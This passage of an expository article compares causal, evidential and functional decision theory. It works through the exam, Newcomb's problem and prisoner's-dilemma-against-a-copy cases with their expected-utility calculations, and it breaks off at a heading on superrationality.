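# Causal and acausal decision theory in dealings with predictors and copies

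## Three ways a choice can bear on an outcome

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the result. Philosophers have been divided over two of its theories since the 1970s. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent evaluates an act only by what the act would cause. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent evaluates an act by how good it should expect the world to be, given that it performs the act. Under functional decision theory (FDT), a newer rival, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or models that procedure.

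In most everyday choices the three agree. They differ when a choice is correlated with a fact it does not cause. This can happen when a predictor has forecast the choice and already acted on the forecast, or when the agent faces a copy, another agent that reasons the same way but does not communicate with it. An agent that notices what it is about to choose then learns something about what the predictor has done or what the copy is doing, although it influences neither.

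### The student who would not study

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who is wondering whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study.

Finding what went wrong requires a few standard terms. The acts here are studying and not studying, and the states, or ways the world might turn out, are passing and failing. Exactly one state will be true. An act and a state together determine an outcome, such as passing after a month without fun. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by a credence.

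The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* supplies utilities for the case:

| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 1 | −8 |
| Does not study | 5 | −2 |

The student should study. He is 90% confident of passing if he studies and only 20% confident if he does not, so studying has an expected utility of 1 × 0.9 + (−8) × 0.1 = 0.1, and not studying has 5 × 0.2 + (−2) × 0.8 = −0.6. His argument for not studying was only that each number in the lower row is higher than the one above it. His mistake was to compare the rows column by column, as though his chance of passing were the same whether or not he studied.

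### Two formulas and a rule

The calculation just made follows EDT's formula:

EU(A) = Σ P(S|A) × U(A & S)

Here A is an act and S is a state. U(A & S) is the utility of doing A when S is true. P(S|A) is the agent's credence in S given that she does A, defined as P(S & A) divided by P(A). Σ means that the products for all the states are added together. EDT recommends the act with the highest total.

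Nothing in this formula depends on why studying and passing go together. CDT puts the reason into the calculation. In the form that David Lewis gave it in *Causal decision theory* (1981), the formula is:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A & K)

Each K is a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. P(K) is her credence that K is true, and U(A & K) is the utility of doing A if K is true. Three such hypotheses matter for the student: he would pass whatever he did, he would pass only if he studied, or he would fail whatever he did. If his credences in these are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, which fit the figures above, then studying scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6. These totals equal EDT's because studying is correlated with passing only because it helps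 to cause it.

Suppose instead that the exam is an aptitude test on which preparation has no effect, and that the aptitude, which nobody can observe directly, also inclines people to study. Those who study still pass 90% of the time, and those who do not still pass 20% of the time. EDT's totals are therefore unchanged, and it still recommends studying. For CDT, the middle hypothesis no longer applies. Either the student will pass regardless, in which case studying lowers his utility by 4 units, or he will fail regardless, in which case it lowers his utility by 6. If he thinks he is equally likely to study or not, his overall credence in passing is 0.55, and CDT's totals are −3.05 for studying and 1.85 for not studying. Both sums use 0.55 because, as Neal (2026) stresses in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Lewis's definition weights the hypotheses by the agent's unconditional credences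 in them, not by her credences given the act.

The aptitude in this story is a common cause of the studying and the pass, so the two go together although neither affects the other. Statisticians call this confounding. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, states the difference between EDT and CDT in statistical terms. EDT compares the average utility of people who do in fact study with that of people who do not, while CDT compares what would happen if an outside intervention made everyone study with what would happen if it kept everyone from studying. Because aptitude is a common cause, once the student learns his aptitude, whether he studies gives him no further evidence about his result. Philosophers say that knowledge of the cause "screens off" the evidence from the symptom.

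*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) introduces FDT. Under FDT, an agent should give the output of its decision procedure that would lead to the best result, counting every place where someone runs or models that procedure. On the aptitude test, FDT gives the same answer as CDT, because having an aptitude does not involve running or modeling the student's decision procedure.

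### Causal, evidential and logical dependence

That last verdict rests on a distinction between kinds of dependence. The familiar kind is causal. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a scribe in Paris who watches a calculator and writes down whatever number it displays. If the display had shown a different number, she would have written that number instead.

Tosses of a coin with an unknown bias illustrate evidential dependence. If the first toss lands heads, one should be somewhat more confident that the next will too, although the first toss does not affect the second. The first result is evidence about the coin's bias, which affects both tosses. Placing the coin on the table heads up would not make the next toss any more likely to land heads.

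Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe can illustrate logical dependence. If 6288 + 1048 is entered into both, a person who sees 7336 on one display can be nearly certain that the other shows it too. No signal passes between the machines. Their displays agree because both machines compute the same sum, and they would agree even if the machines differed in design. A fault in one machine might break the match, so the dependence can be weaker or stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation "subjunctive dependence" and treat causal dependence as a special case of it.

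Yudkowsky and Soares argue that calculators can agree without a common cause, such as the shared knowledge human engineers used to build them. Two calculators on different sides of the universe, made by species that discovered arithmetic separately, would also agree. They also distinguish logical dependence from coincidence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would leave the one in Tokyo pink.

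Acausal dependence is a link between a choice and a fact that the choice does not cause. It includes both evidential and logical dependence. Reading one calculator gives excellent evidence about the other, so an agent who follows EDT will respond to a logical link whenever she knows of it. But evidence can also exist without a shared computation, as in the coin example. EDT and FDT can therefore agree about a copy and disagree about an aptitude test. CDT gives weight only to causal dependence, as in the scribe example.

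Logical dependence is the hardest of the three to make precise. A procedure that gives a certain answer to a certain input does so necessarily, so asking what would follow if it gave a different answer is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and they call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They regard the difficulty as technical, and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false, even though it may turn out to be a necessary truth. This makes it plausible that a satisfactory account exists, but until someone supplies one, FDT's verdict on a case will depend partly on a judgment about which things count as running or modelling the agent's procedure.

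### When dominance is safe

The student's argument against studying relied on dominance, the principle that one act is better than another if it gives more in every state. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, show how badly the principle can fail when used without qualification. A moviegoer parks her car, and an extortionist offers to leave her windshield alone for $10. She has good reason to believe him. Whether she returns to a broken windshield or an unbroken one, she would rather have kept the $10. She therefore follows dominance and refuses to pay, and ends up paying $1,000 for new glass.

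The principle fails for the moviegoer because her payment influences the state of her windshield. Causal dominance repairs it by restricting it to states the agent cannot influence: one act is better than another if it gives more in every such state. This rules out the moviegoer's case, and also the ordinary exam, since the student can influence the result. Causal dominance does apply to the aptitude test, where it recommends not studying. CDT implies causal dominance because Lewis's formula gives each hypothesis K the same weight P(K) whichever act is being evaluated, so an act that does better under every K must have the higher total.

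Defenders of EDT think this restriction is too weak. They say the states must also be probabilistically independent of the acts, so that doing one act rather than another gives no evidence about which state is true. Many readers made this objection in letters to Scientific American (1974) about Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills the boxes. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* observes that each side in effect accuses the other of the student's error, dividing up the states in the wrong way. Everyone accepts dominance reasoning when the states are independent of the acts both causally and probabilistically. When the states are only causally independent, appealing to dominance assumes that causal independence is enough, which is the point in dispute.

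Some philosophers on the causal side reject it too. Spencer and Wells describe a white button and a black button, each connected to a box. A predictor has put $100 in the box whose button she expects the agent not to press, and left the other box empty. Pressing with the right hand earns a $5 bonus, but the predictor forecasts right-handed presses with 90% accuracy and left-handed ones with 50%. Wherever the money is, pressing either button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing the same button with the left, so using the right hand causally dominates using the left. Yet people who press right-handed average $15, and people who press left-handed average $50.

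Spencer and Wells conclude that a rational agent uses her left hand, and they use a different argument to defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist can still insist on the $5, but she can no longer claim that everyone who takes causes seriously must accept causal dominance.

### Where the dispute came from

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) set out the theory later named EDT, without mentioning causes. In 1969 Robert Nozick published a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb, in which Jeffrey's formula recommends one act and dominance recommends the other. Robert Stalnaker came across the puzzle and proposed a remedy in a letter to David Lewis dated 21 May 1972, later published as *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker 1980). He suggested replacing P(S|A) with the agent's credence in a conditional of the form "if I were to do A, S would come about".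 An act can be a sign of something good without contributing to it, he wrote, and "only an ostrich" would treat that as a reason for doing it. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed the proposal and distinguished causal from evidential theories. Lewis's 1981 version used dependency hypotheses, and he argued that the existing causal theories shared one idea and differed mainly in emphasis. Jeffrey did not defend the verdict his formula seemed to give in Newcomb's problem, and according to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) of Ellery Eells's book on the subject, he thought CDT had the right answer.

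The causal theories differ in some unusual cases. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows that, under a few standard assumptions, Stalnaker's formula and Lewis's give the same totals if there is always a fact about which outcome each act would produce. Where there is no such fact, Stalnaker's version goes wrong. Suppose someone may pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads, and suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land. Neither "if I bet, I would lose $99" nor "if I bet, I would lose $100" is true. The agent gives both a credence of zero, so the bet gets an expected utility of zero and looks no worse than declining, even though it is certain to lose money. Lewis's version avoids this problem because its hypotheses can state the chances of each result. The choice between the two versions seldom matters in cases with a predictor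 or a copy.

The important question is whether correlations that the agent does not cause should count as reasons for acting. Lewis thought that counting them was "an irrational policy of managing the news". The student who prepares for the aptitude test gets evidence of a good result but does not change the result. In EDT's favor, it needs only conditional credences, which have an exact definition, and not a concept of causation, which philosophers have long found hard to define. EDT also never recommends an act when the agent would be happier to learn that she had chosen another, whereas CDT sometimes does. FDT counts correlations that come from a shared computation but not those, like the student's, that come from another kind of common cause. As Neal notes, the debate has produced no consensus in the fifty-seven years since Nozick's paper.

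## Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills the boxes

Newcomb's problem replaces the hidden aptitude in the aptitude test case with a predictor's forecast. A woman faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both boxes (two-boxing), and she keeps what she finds. Earlier, a predictor examined her and forecast her choice. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to one-box and left it empty if he expected her to two-box. She knows all of this except what he forecast, and she has good evidence that his forecasts are usually right.

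| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal lists thirteen conditions the case must meet, some of which other writers seldom state. The woman chooses after the predictor has filled the boxes, with plenty of time to think. She cares only about the money, values every dollar equally, and will never play again. The predictor works from evidence and cannot see the future. The match probability, r, is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. Finally, nothing she knows about herself should change her credence that his forecast matches her choice. Without that last condition, the puzzle disappears. If she knew that he leaves the box empty for every philosophy student, and she were one, she could infer that it was empty, and EDT, like CDT, would recommend taking both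 boxes.

### What each theory calculates

If the chooser one-boxes, the probability that the predictor foresaw it is r, and the same holds if she two-boxes. EDT's totals are therefore:

EU(one box) = r × 1,000,000 + (1 − r) × 0 = 1,000,000r

EU(both boxes) = (1 − r) × 1,001,000 + r × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r

The first total is higher when 2,000,000r is more than 1,001,000, or r is above 0.5005. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the totals are $900,000 and $101,000. With one who is right 51% of the time, they are $510,000 and $491,000, so EDT still recommends one box. The threshold is low because the million is much larger than the thousand. If the opaque box could hold only $10,000, r would have to exceed 0.55.

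Nozick presumed that nobody would one-box if the predictor's accuracy were only 0.6. Neal thinks that many people would. The nearest thing to evidence is an experiment that Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices, and that 92% of those who had taken one box had found the prize in it, compared with 17% of those who had taken both. Sixty-five percent of the 40 took one box. The program did not exist, the stakes were about a dollar, and the advertised accuracy was far above 0.6, so the result does not settle whether Nozick or Neal is right.

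CDT uses the chooser's unconditional credence that the predictor expected one-boxing. Calling that credence p:

EU(one box) = 1,000,000p

EU(both boxes) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 for every value of p. The calculation does not include r, although r can still influence p. If r is 0.9 and she is nearly sure that she will take both boxes, she should think it about 10% likely that the million is there, so her expected totals are roughly $100,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. She expects much less money as she becomes more confident that she will follow CDT and take both boxes, but two-boxing is ratifiable, meaning that CDT still recommends it once she is certain of doing it.

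Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends taking one box if the predictor makes the forecast by modelling the agent's decision procedure. The procedure's output then determines both what the predictor puts in the box and what the agent takes.

### The friend behind the boxes

Nozick illustrated the case for two-boxing with a friend who can see into the opaque box through its open back but may not speak. Whether she sees a million dollars or nothing, she hopes the chooser will take both boxes, because that yields $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone. The chooser knows what the friend would advise without hearing it, and it seems perverse to ignore the advice of a well-wisher who has more information.

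An evidentialist can reply that the advice is right for someone who knows what the friend knows. Once the chooser has seen inside the box, her choice is no longer evidence about its contents, so EDT also recommends taking both. Neal quotes Arif Ahmed's 2014 book, which makes this reply about a similar case. Ahmed adds that it begs the question against EDT to assume that such a change in the evidence is irrelevant unless the agent also learns something about causes.

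The reply is consistent, but it commits the evidentialist to an odd attitude to information. Wells calculates in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019) that when r is 0.9, the evidentialist would pay up to $799,000 not to look in the box, because she expects $900,000 if she chooses without looking and $101,000 if she looks.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers argue their case with a taunt, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Suppose ten one-boxers and ten two-boxers play against a predictor who is right nine times in ten. Nine of the one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and one leaves with nothing. Nine of the two-boxers leave with $1,000 and one leaves with $1,001,000. One-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers average $101,000, and everyone could have foreseen these averages. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, call this the best-known argument for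 EDT.

Wells points out that one version of the argument is circular. EDT tells people to maximize the expected return on an act, so anyone who assumes that rational people do this has assumed EDT. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, where the best explanation for one-boxers being richer is that they choose better.

Causal theorists have a different explanation for why one-boxers end up richer, which is that the predictor offered the two groups different amounts. Lewis wrote in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Nine of the ten two-boxers faced an empty opaque box, so they could have had $1,000 or nothing, and they took the $1,000. Nine of the ten one-boxers could have had $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, and they took the smaller sum. Only the two-boxers took the most they could get. James Joyce gave the same reply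 in his 1999 book on CDT. Neither denies that it pays to be a one-boxer. Causal theorists generally accept that anyone who could become one before the forecast should do so, but they do not think this makes it rational to take only one box afterward.

Wells tests the reply with a variant he calls Bluecomb, in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box if he judges that the chooser has blue eyes. If blue-eyed people happen to one-box and others happen to two-box, the one-boxers will be far richer, but nobody would conclude that they choose well. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan and rewards some neural property that one-boxers tend to have. He argues that this property explains their wealth just as eye colour does in Bluecomb. For an evidentialist, the cases differ because people know the colour of their own eyes, so in Bluecomb the choice is not evidence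 about the box, and EDT recommends taking both. Bluecomb therefore shows that a gap in wealth need not reflect a difference in rationality, but it is not a counterexample to EDT.

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, challenges the claim that two-boxers had no opportunity to get the million. He imagines that Jones faces a machine with two buttons, M and O. At first, O pays $1,000 and M pays nothing. A chip in Jones's brain watches for a pattern that always appears a few seconds before a decision to press M, and sometimes appears without one. If the chip detects the pattern, an onlooker, Black, reprograms the machine so that either button pays an extra $1,000,000. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M is one-boxing. Jones has the opportunity to press M, because nobody stops him. He has no opportunity to press M without getting the million, because Black has made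 sure that nobody does so. Ahmed concludes that Jones has an opportunity to get the million, even if he presses O and leaves with $1,000.

The step about Black comes from a debate over free will, in which Harry Frankfurt's followers hold that a person who stands ready to block an act removes the opportunity for it. Ahmed's conclusion depends on that view, and a causal theorist may reject it. She might instead say that when the pattern has not appeared, Jones cannot press M. But that answer is awkward for her, because CDT compares pressing M with pressing O as though he could do either.

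The dispute rests on a disagreement about which people to compare. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, a 2021 blog post that shares Lewis's title, Schwarz argues that winnings are evidence of good choices only among people who face the same choice. He imagines a dinner at which the host offers a five-star menu to followers of CDT and a choice of rotten meat or stale bread to followers of EDT. The followers of CDT eat better, but that is no evidence for CDT. Schwarz holds that two people face the same choice only if everything outside their control is the same, including what is in the opaque box. By that standard, two-boxers always do better. Ahmed holds that people face the same choice if they have the same information, in which case one-boxers do better. Schwarz, who favours two-boxing, admits that he cannot defend his own standard without begging the question, and he thinks Ahmed cannot either.

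Lewis had already reached much the same result. He asked whether a predictor could penalize evidentialists instead, by promising the million to anyone he expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standards. No predictor could, because a convincing promise to reward a choice makes that choice the one EDT recommends. Evidentialists can therefore consistently deny that anyone could knowingly lose out by being rational. Lewis called the result a standoff.

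If average winnings did decide between theories, they would also count against EDT in other cases. Schwarz describes one from Frank Arntzenius about baseball bets. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. Whether she hears that she will win or lose, the Red Sox bet looks $1 better, so EDT recommends it, and its followers lose an average of 70 cents a game. Followers of CDT bet on the Yankees and gain an average of 70 cents. Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent and averages over the wrong set of acts.

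*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes a signalling game in which evidentialists average 42 units of utility and followers of one version of CDT average 127. Lowering a single payoff reverses the ranking, although that payoff has no bearing on the decision the two theories disagree about. Weatherson argues that average winnings indicate which theory it would have been best to adopt at the outset, and that neither theory tells an agent to choose on that basis. That seems right, so the "why ain't you rich?" taunt has little force when an evidentialist uses it. Defenders of FDT are better placed to use it, because they think an agent should choose as if selecting her decision procedure.

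### A predictor who never errs

When r is 1, EDT's totals become $1,000,000 and $1,000, and some philosophers think the choice is only between those two sums. The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this view, following Howard Sobel. A one-boxer is certain to get the million, but she would still have had $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes.

This answer depends on how one judges what would have happened. Lewis holds the past fixed, so if a one-boxer had taken both boxes, the million would still have been there and the predictor would have been wrong. A perfect record therefore gives a causal theorist no reason to change her mind unless her choice somehow produces the forecast, which would make the contents of the box an effect of that choice. Weatherson worries that a predictor who succeeds with probability 1 may come too close to such backwards causation, and suggests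 that anyone who shares the worry should allow for a tiny chance of error. Neal leaves perfect prediction out of his analysis because he does not see how anyone could be absolutely certain that a predictor was perfect.

### Neal's realistic predictor

Neal argues in his August 2026 paper that the low threshold makes Newcomb's problem feasible to stage with present-day methods, although some philosophers have doubted that anyone could face it. His predictor sorts people into categories by ordinary facts, such as whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. Those four facts give sixteen categories. To learn how people in each category choose, the predictor first runs trials on people he deceives into thinking that his forecasts already have a certain accuracy. If their choices would not allow that accuracy,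 he tries a lower figure on a new group, and continues until he can achieve the accuracy he advertises.

One of Neal's examples divides the population into two categories. The larger contains 80% of the population, and 5% of its members one-box. The smaller contains the other 20%, and 55% of its members one-box. If the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each category, he is right about 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. He can even out these figures by always forecasting one-boxing in the smaller category and forecasting it for a random 13.9% of the larger one. He is then right about 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers, and the expected payoffs under EDT are $770,000 for taking one box and $231,000 for taking both.

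It is harder to ensure that choosers cannot guess the forecast from what they know about themselves. If a chooser does not know her category or anything else that bears on the forecast, she has no reason to expect the predictor's accuracy in her case to differ from its overall accuracy. Neal also calculates what she should believe if she knows her category but has little idea how its members choose. With two categories of equal size and an overall accuracy of 0.7, her credence that the forecast matches her choice stays at 0.7. If the categories contain 80% and 20% of people, it is 0.717 in the larger and 0.631 in the smaller. Strictly speaking, this breaks one of his conditions, but both figures are well above the threshold at which EDT and CDT start to disagree.

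Neal thinks that people in such a situation should take both boxes. He argues from a simpler case, the impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for everybody. If most people in the population would one-box, he puts $1,000,000 in every opaque box, and if most would two-box, he leaves every one empty. Suppose the choosers learn that the majority is 80%, but not which choice it makes. A chooser who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely, and who regards herself as typical, should treat her own choice as evidence. If she one-boxes, her credence that most people one-box becomes (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. EDT therefore favours one-boxing, with an expected payoff of $800,000 against $201,000 for two-boxing. Yet everyone in the population has the same amount in the opaque box, so every two-boxer leaves with exactly $1,000 more than every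 one-boxer, and one-boxers cannot defend their choice by saying that they end up richer.

Neal then returns to individual forecasts. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading, diet and much else, and a predictor there who is somehow right 80% of the time. Any of these differences might connect a person's choice with the earlier choices from which the predictor learned. Neal argues that a chooser who knew the connection would see that it gave her no reason to leave $1,000 behind. Since that is true of every possible connection, he thinks it is also true when she does not know which one is real. He suspects that many people one-box because the causes are too complicated to picture, and that they fall into what Shafir and Tversky called "quasi-magical thinking".

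The impersonal case advances the argument about riches, because EDT recommends one-boxing even though the one-boxers in any population are the poorer group. An evidentialist can reply that if the predictor visited many towns, one-boxers would be richer on average, since most of them would live in towns where the boxes were full. That reply brings back the question of which people to compare, which Schwarz found no neutral way to answer. Neal's inference from every known connection to an unknown one resembles the argument from the friend's advice, and Ahmed would resist it for the same reason. Neal has shown that a modest predictor is possible and has made two-boxing more intuitive, but someone who accepts EDT on reflection need not give it up.

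### When the chooser may be the simulation

Neal does not think statistics could give an accuracy like 0.9999, because some people's choices will depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind or whether their pencil breaks, and only a detailed simulation of the person and the room could capture that. Scott Aaronson made a similar point in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He called the prediction problem "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can solve it reliably must have a simulation of you so detailed that it amounts to another copy of you. Both authors ask how the chooser can tell that she is not the copy. Neal assumes a functionalist view of the mind, on which a detailed enough simulation of a person is itself conscious. The simulated participant would have thoughts just like the real one's, and neither could tell which she was.

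If she is the real participant, taking both boxes gains her $1,000 and does not affect what is in the opaque box. If she is the simulation, the predictor is waiting to see what she does, and choosing one box causes him to put in the million. The table shows how much her choice adds to the real participant's winnings, given a credence of 1/2 that she is the simulation.

| | She is real | She is simulated | Expected amount |
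|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $0 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $0 | $500 |

CDT therefore recommends one-boxing, by $499,500. The other participant's choice also affects the winnings, but it adds the same amount to both rows, so it doesn't change the comparison. The predictor's accuracy doesn't change it either. Two-boxing no longer dominates, because one-boxing is better if she is the simulation, and she cannot influence whether she is. CDT would recommend one-boxing at any credence above 1 in 1,001 that she is the simulation. EDT also recommends one-boxing, by $999,000 × r. When r is close to 1, that is about twice CDT's margin, because EDT also counts what her choice indicates about the other participant.

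CDT gives this answer only if the simulated participant wants the real one to have the money. She cannot spend it herself, since the predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after she chooses. If she cares nothing for the real participant, her choice matters to her only if she is real, and CDT recommends taking both boxes again. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the two have nearly identical thoughts and she is never sure she is not the real one. Even slight concern is enough. If she thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated, CDT recommends taking one box as long as she would, as the simulation, value a dollar for the real participant more than a thousandth as much as she would if she were real. But the original problem did not require the chooser to have any such concern.

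The argument also requires the simulation to be conscious. Someone convinced that no simulation could have experiences can conclude that she is the real participant. Neal accepts that she should then treat the forecast like one based on statistics and take both boxes. FDT does not depend on this assumption, since the simulation runs her decision procedure whether or not it is conscious.

Whether this is still Newcomb's problem is debatable, because in the standard case the chooser knows that the predictor has already filled the boxes, and here she does not. Neal thinks that if her uncertainty disqualifies the case, no Newcomb problem with near-perfect prediction is possible. If it does not, CDT recommends taking one box. He argues that either way, the appeal of one-boxing against a nearly infallible predictor does not count in favour of EDT.

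Neal's argument works only if near-perfect prediction requires a simulation that the chooser could mistake for herself. That may be too strong an assumption, since many people have settled views about Newcomb's problem, and a predictor could forecast their choices from what they have said about it. Neal might reply that such people could guess the forecast, which would violate his condition on what choosers know. This answer is convincing for a philosopher who has published a defence of two-boxing, but less so for someone who has never heard of the problem and whose reasoning about it a good psychologist could foresee.

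## The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the copy receives a payoff of her own, unlike the simulated copy of the chooser in Newcomb's problem. Two players decide separately whether to cooperate or defect, and each player's payoff depends on both decisions. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker gave it its name and the story of two prisoners who can stay silent or confess. The table shows one player's payoffs in units of utility. The other player's payoffs are the same with the roles exchanged.

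| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Defects | 2 | 0 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses R for the reward for mutual cooperation (here 1), P for the punishment for mutual defection (0), T for the temptation to defect alone (2), and S for the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (−1). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

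CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend defecting against a player whose choice has no connection with one's own, but they disagree when the other player is a copy.

### How alike the players must be

The match probability, r, is now the probability that the other player does what the agent does. If it is the same whether she cooperates or defects, EDT's totals are:

EU(cooperate) = r × R + (1 − r) × S

EU(defect) = r × P + (1 − r) × T

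Cooperating has the higher total when r × (R − P) is greater than (1 − r) × (T − S). Solving for r gives the general condition:

r > (T − S) / ((R − P) + (T − S))

For the payoffs above, the threshold is 3 / (1 + 3) = 0.75. If r is 0.8, cooperating is worth 0.6 and defecting is worth 0.4. If r is 0.7, cooperating is worth 0.4 and defecting is worth 0.6.

The threshold is always above one half, because T − S is always larger than R − P, but it varies greatly with the payoffs. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici 2023) gives an example with payoffs of $2,100, $1,100, $1,000 and $0. Mutual cooperation is only $100 better than mutual defection, and r must exceed 0.9545. So two people can be similar enough for EDT to recommend cooperation in one game but not in another.

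Under CDT, if the agent has credence q that the other player will cooperate, the expected payoff is 2q − 1 for cooperating and 2q for defecting, so defecting is better by 1 for every q. Two copies who follow CDT therefore both defect and get 0. FDT recommends cooperating with an exact copy because the same procedure produces both choices, so the only possible results are 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect.

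### Two Newcomb problems side by side

These calculations closely resemble the ones for Newcomb's problem. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are really one. Each of his prisoners may take or leave a transparent box containing $1,000. A prisoner who leaves it gets nothing for doing so, but her partner receives $1,000,000. Leaving the box is cooperating, and taking it is defecting. Every outcome for a prisoner then corresponds to one for the chooser in Newcomb's problem:

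| Lewis's prisoner | Chooser in Newcomb's problem | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the thousand, and so does her partner | One-boxes, as the predictor expected | $1,000,000 |
| Leaves the thousand, but her partner takes his | One-boxes, but the predictor expected two-boxing | $0 |
| Takes the thousand, but her partner leaves his | Two-boxes, but the predictor expected one-boxing | $1,001,000 |
| Takes the thousand, and so does her partner | Two-boxes, as the predictor expected | $1,000 |

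The payoffs match, but the million depends on a forecast in Newcomb's problem and on the partner's choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Lewis removes this difference in stages. The forecast need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody even has to make a forecast, provided the million depends on some process whose result could support one. One such process is to put a replica of the chooser in the same predicament and see what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a computer simulation or simply another person, and it need not be a very good one. A fellow prisoner is another person in the same predicament, so each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem in which the other serves as the predictor.

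With Lewis's payoffs, the threshold is 0.5005, as in Newcomb's problem. Lewis concluded that anyone who one-boxes because one-boxers usually find the million has the same reason to cooperate with a like-minded partner. He would take both boxes and defect, however certain he was that his partner would decide as he did.

Lewis also used the argument against people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as too strange to teach us anything, since prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". But he conceded that EDT and CDT agree when the players are not alike enough. Few real dilemmas have payoffs as lopsided as his, so the two theories may not disagree about many of them.

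### What the players must believe about each other

Jordan Howard Sobel objected in 1985 that some prisoner's dilemmas are not Newcomb problems even when the players are almost certain to choose alike. Suppose a player is 99% sure that she will cooperate and, on separate grounds, 99% sure that the other player will. The probability that they choose alike is about 0.98. But her choice is no evidence about his, so if she defects she should still be 99% sure that he cooperates. With the payoffs in the first table, EDT's expected values are 0.98 for cooperating and 1.98 for defecting.

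Badici accepts that such cases exist but denies that they refute Lewis. He argues that similar reasoning is what makes another person a good replica, and that two people can be likely to do the same thing without it. Lewis's own definition of reliability already handles the example, because it averages the agent's credence in a match given that she cooperates and her credence in a match given that she defects. Here those are 0.99 and 0.01, so the average is 0.5, well below the threshold. Sobel's example shows why r should not be inferred from how often two players agree overall.

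José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2013 that a player with the beliefs needed for a Newcomb problem is not in a prisoner's dilemma. He holds that a player in a true prisoner's dilemma must take all four outcomes seriously. If she is confident that her partner is her replica, she will regard the two outcomes in which they choose differently as practically impossible. Badici replies that Lewis's argument only needs the replica's choice to match hers slightly more often than chance, which leaves all four outcomes possible. Céspedes also sides with Lewis in *There are replicas and replicas* (2013).

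That reply does not cover an exact copy. But Bermúdez's argument about that case would also imply that someone facing a nearly infallible predictor is not in a Newcomb problem. She too regards two of the four outcomes as practically impossible, and philosophers still treat her situation as a Newcomb problem.

Bermúdez later added that a prisoner plays against someone who is also reasoning strategically, whereas Newcomb's predictor has no preferences about the outcome and only responds to the chooser. Badici answers that the predictor does choose and prefers to be right. This is a little strained, since wanting to be right does not give the predictor a dilemma of his own. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, holds that both parties face a dilemma only in versions where the predictor, like the chooser, prefers a correct forecast of one-boxing to a correct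 forecast of two-boxing. However, EDT's and CDT's formulas include only one agent's payoffs and credences, not the other party's preferences, and Lewis's comparison holds for those payoffs and credences.

### Superrationality

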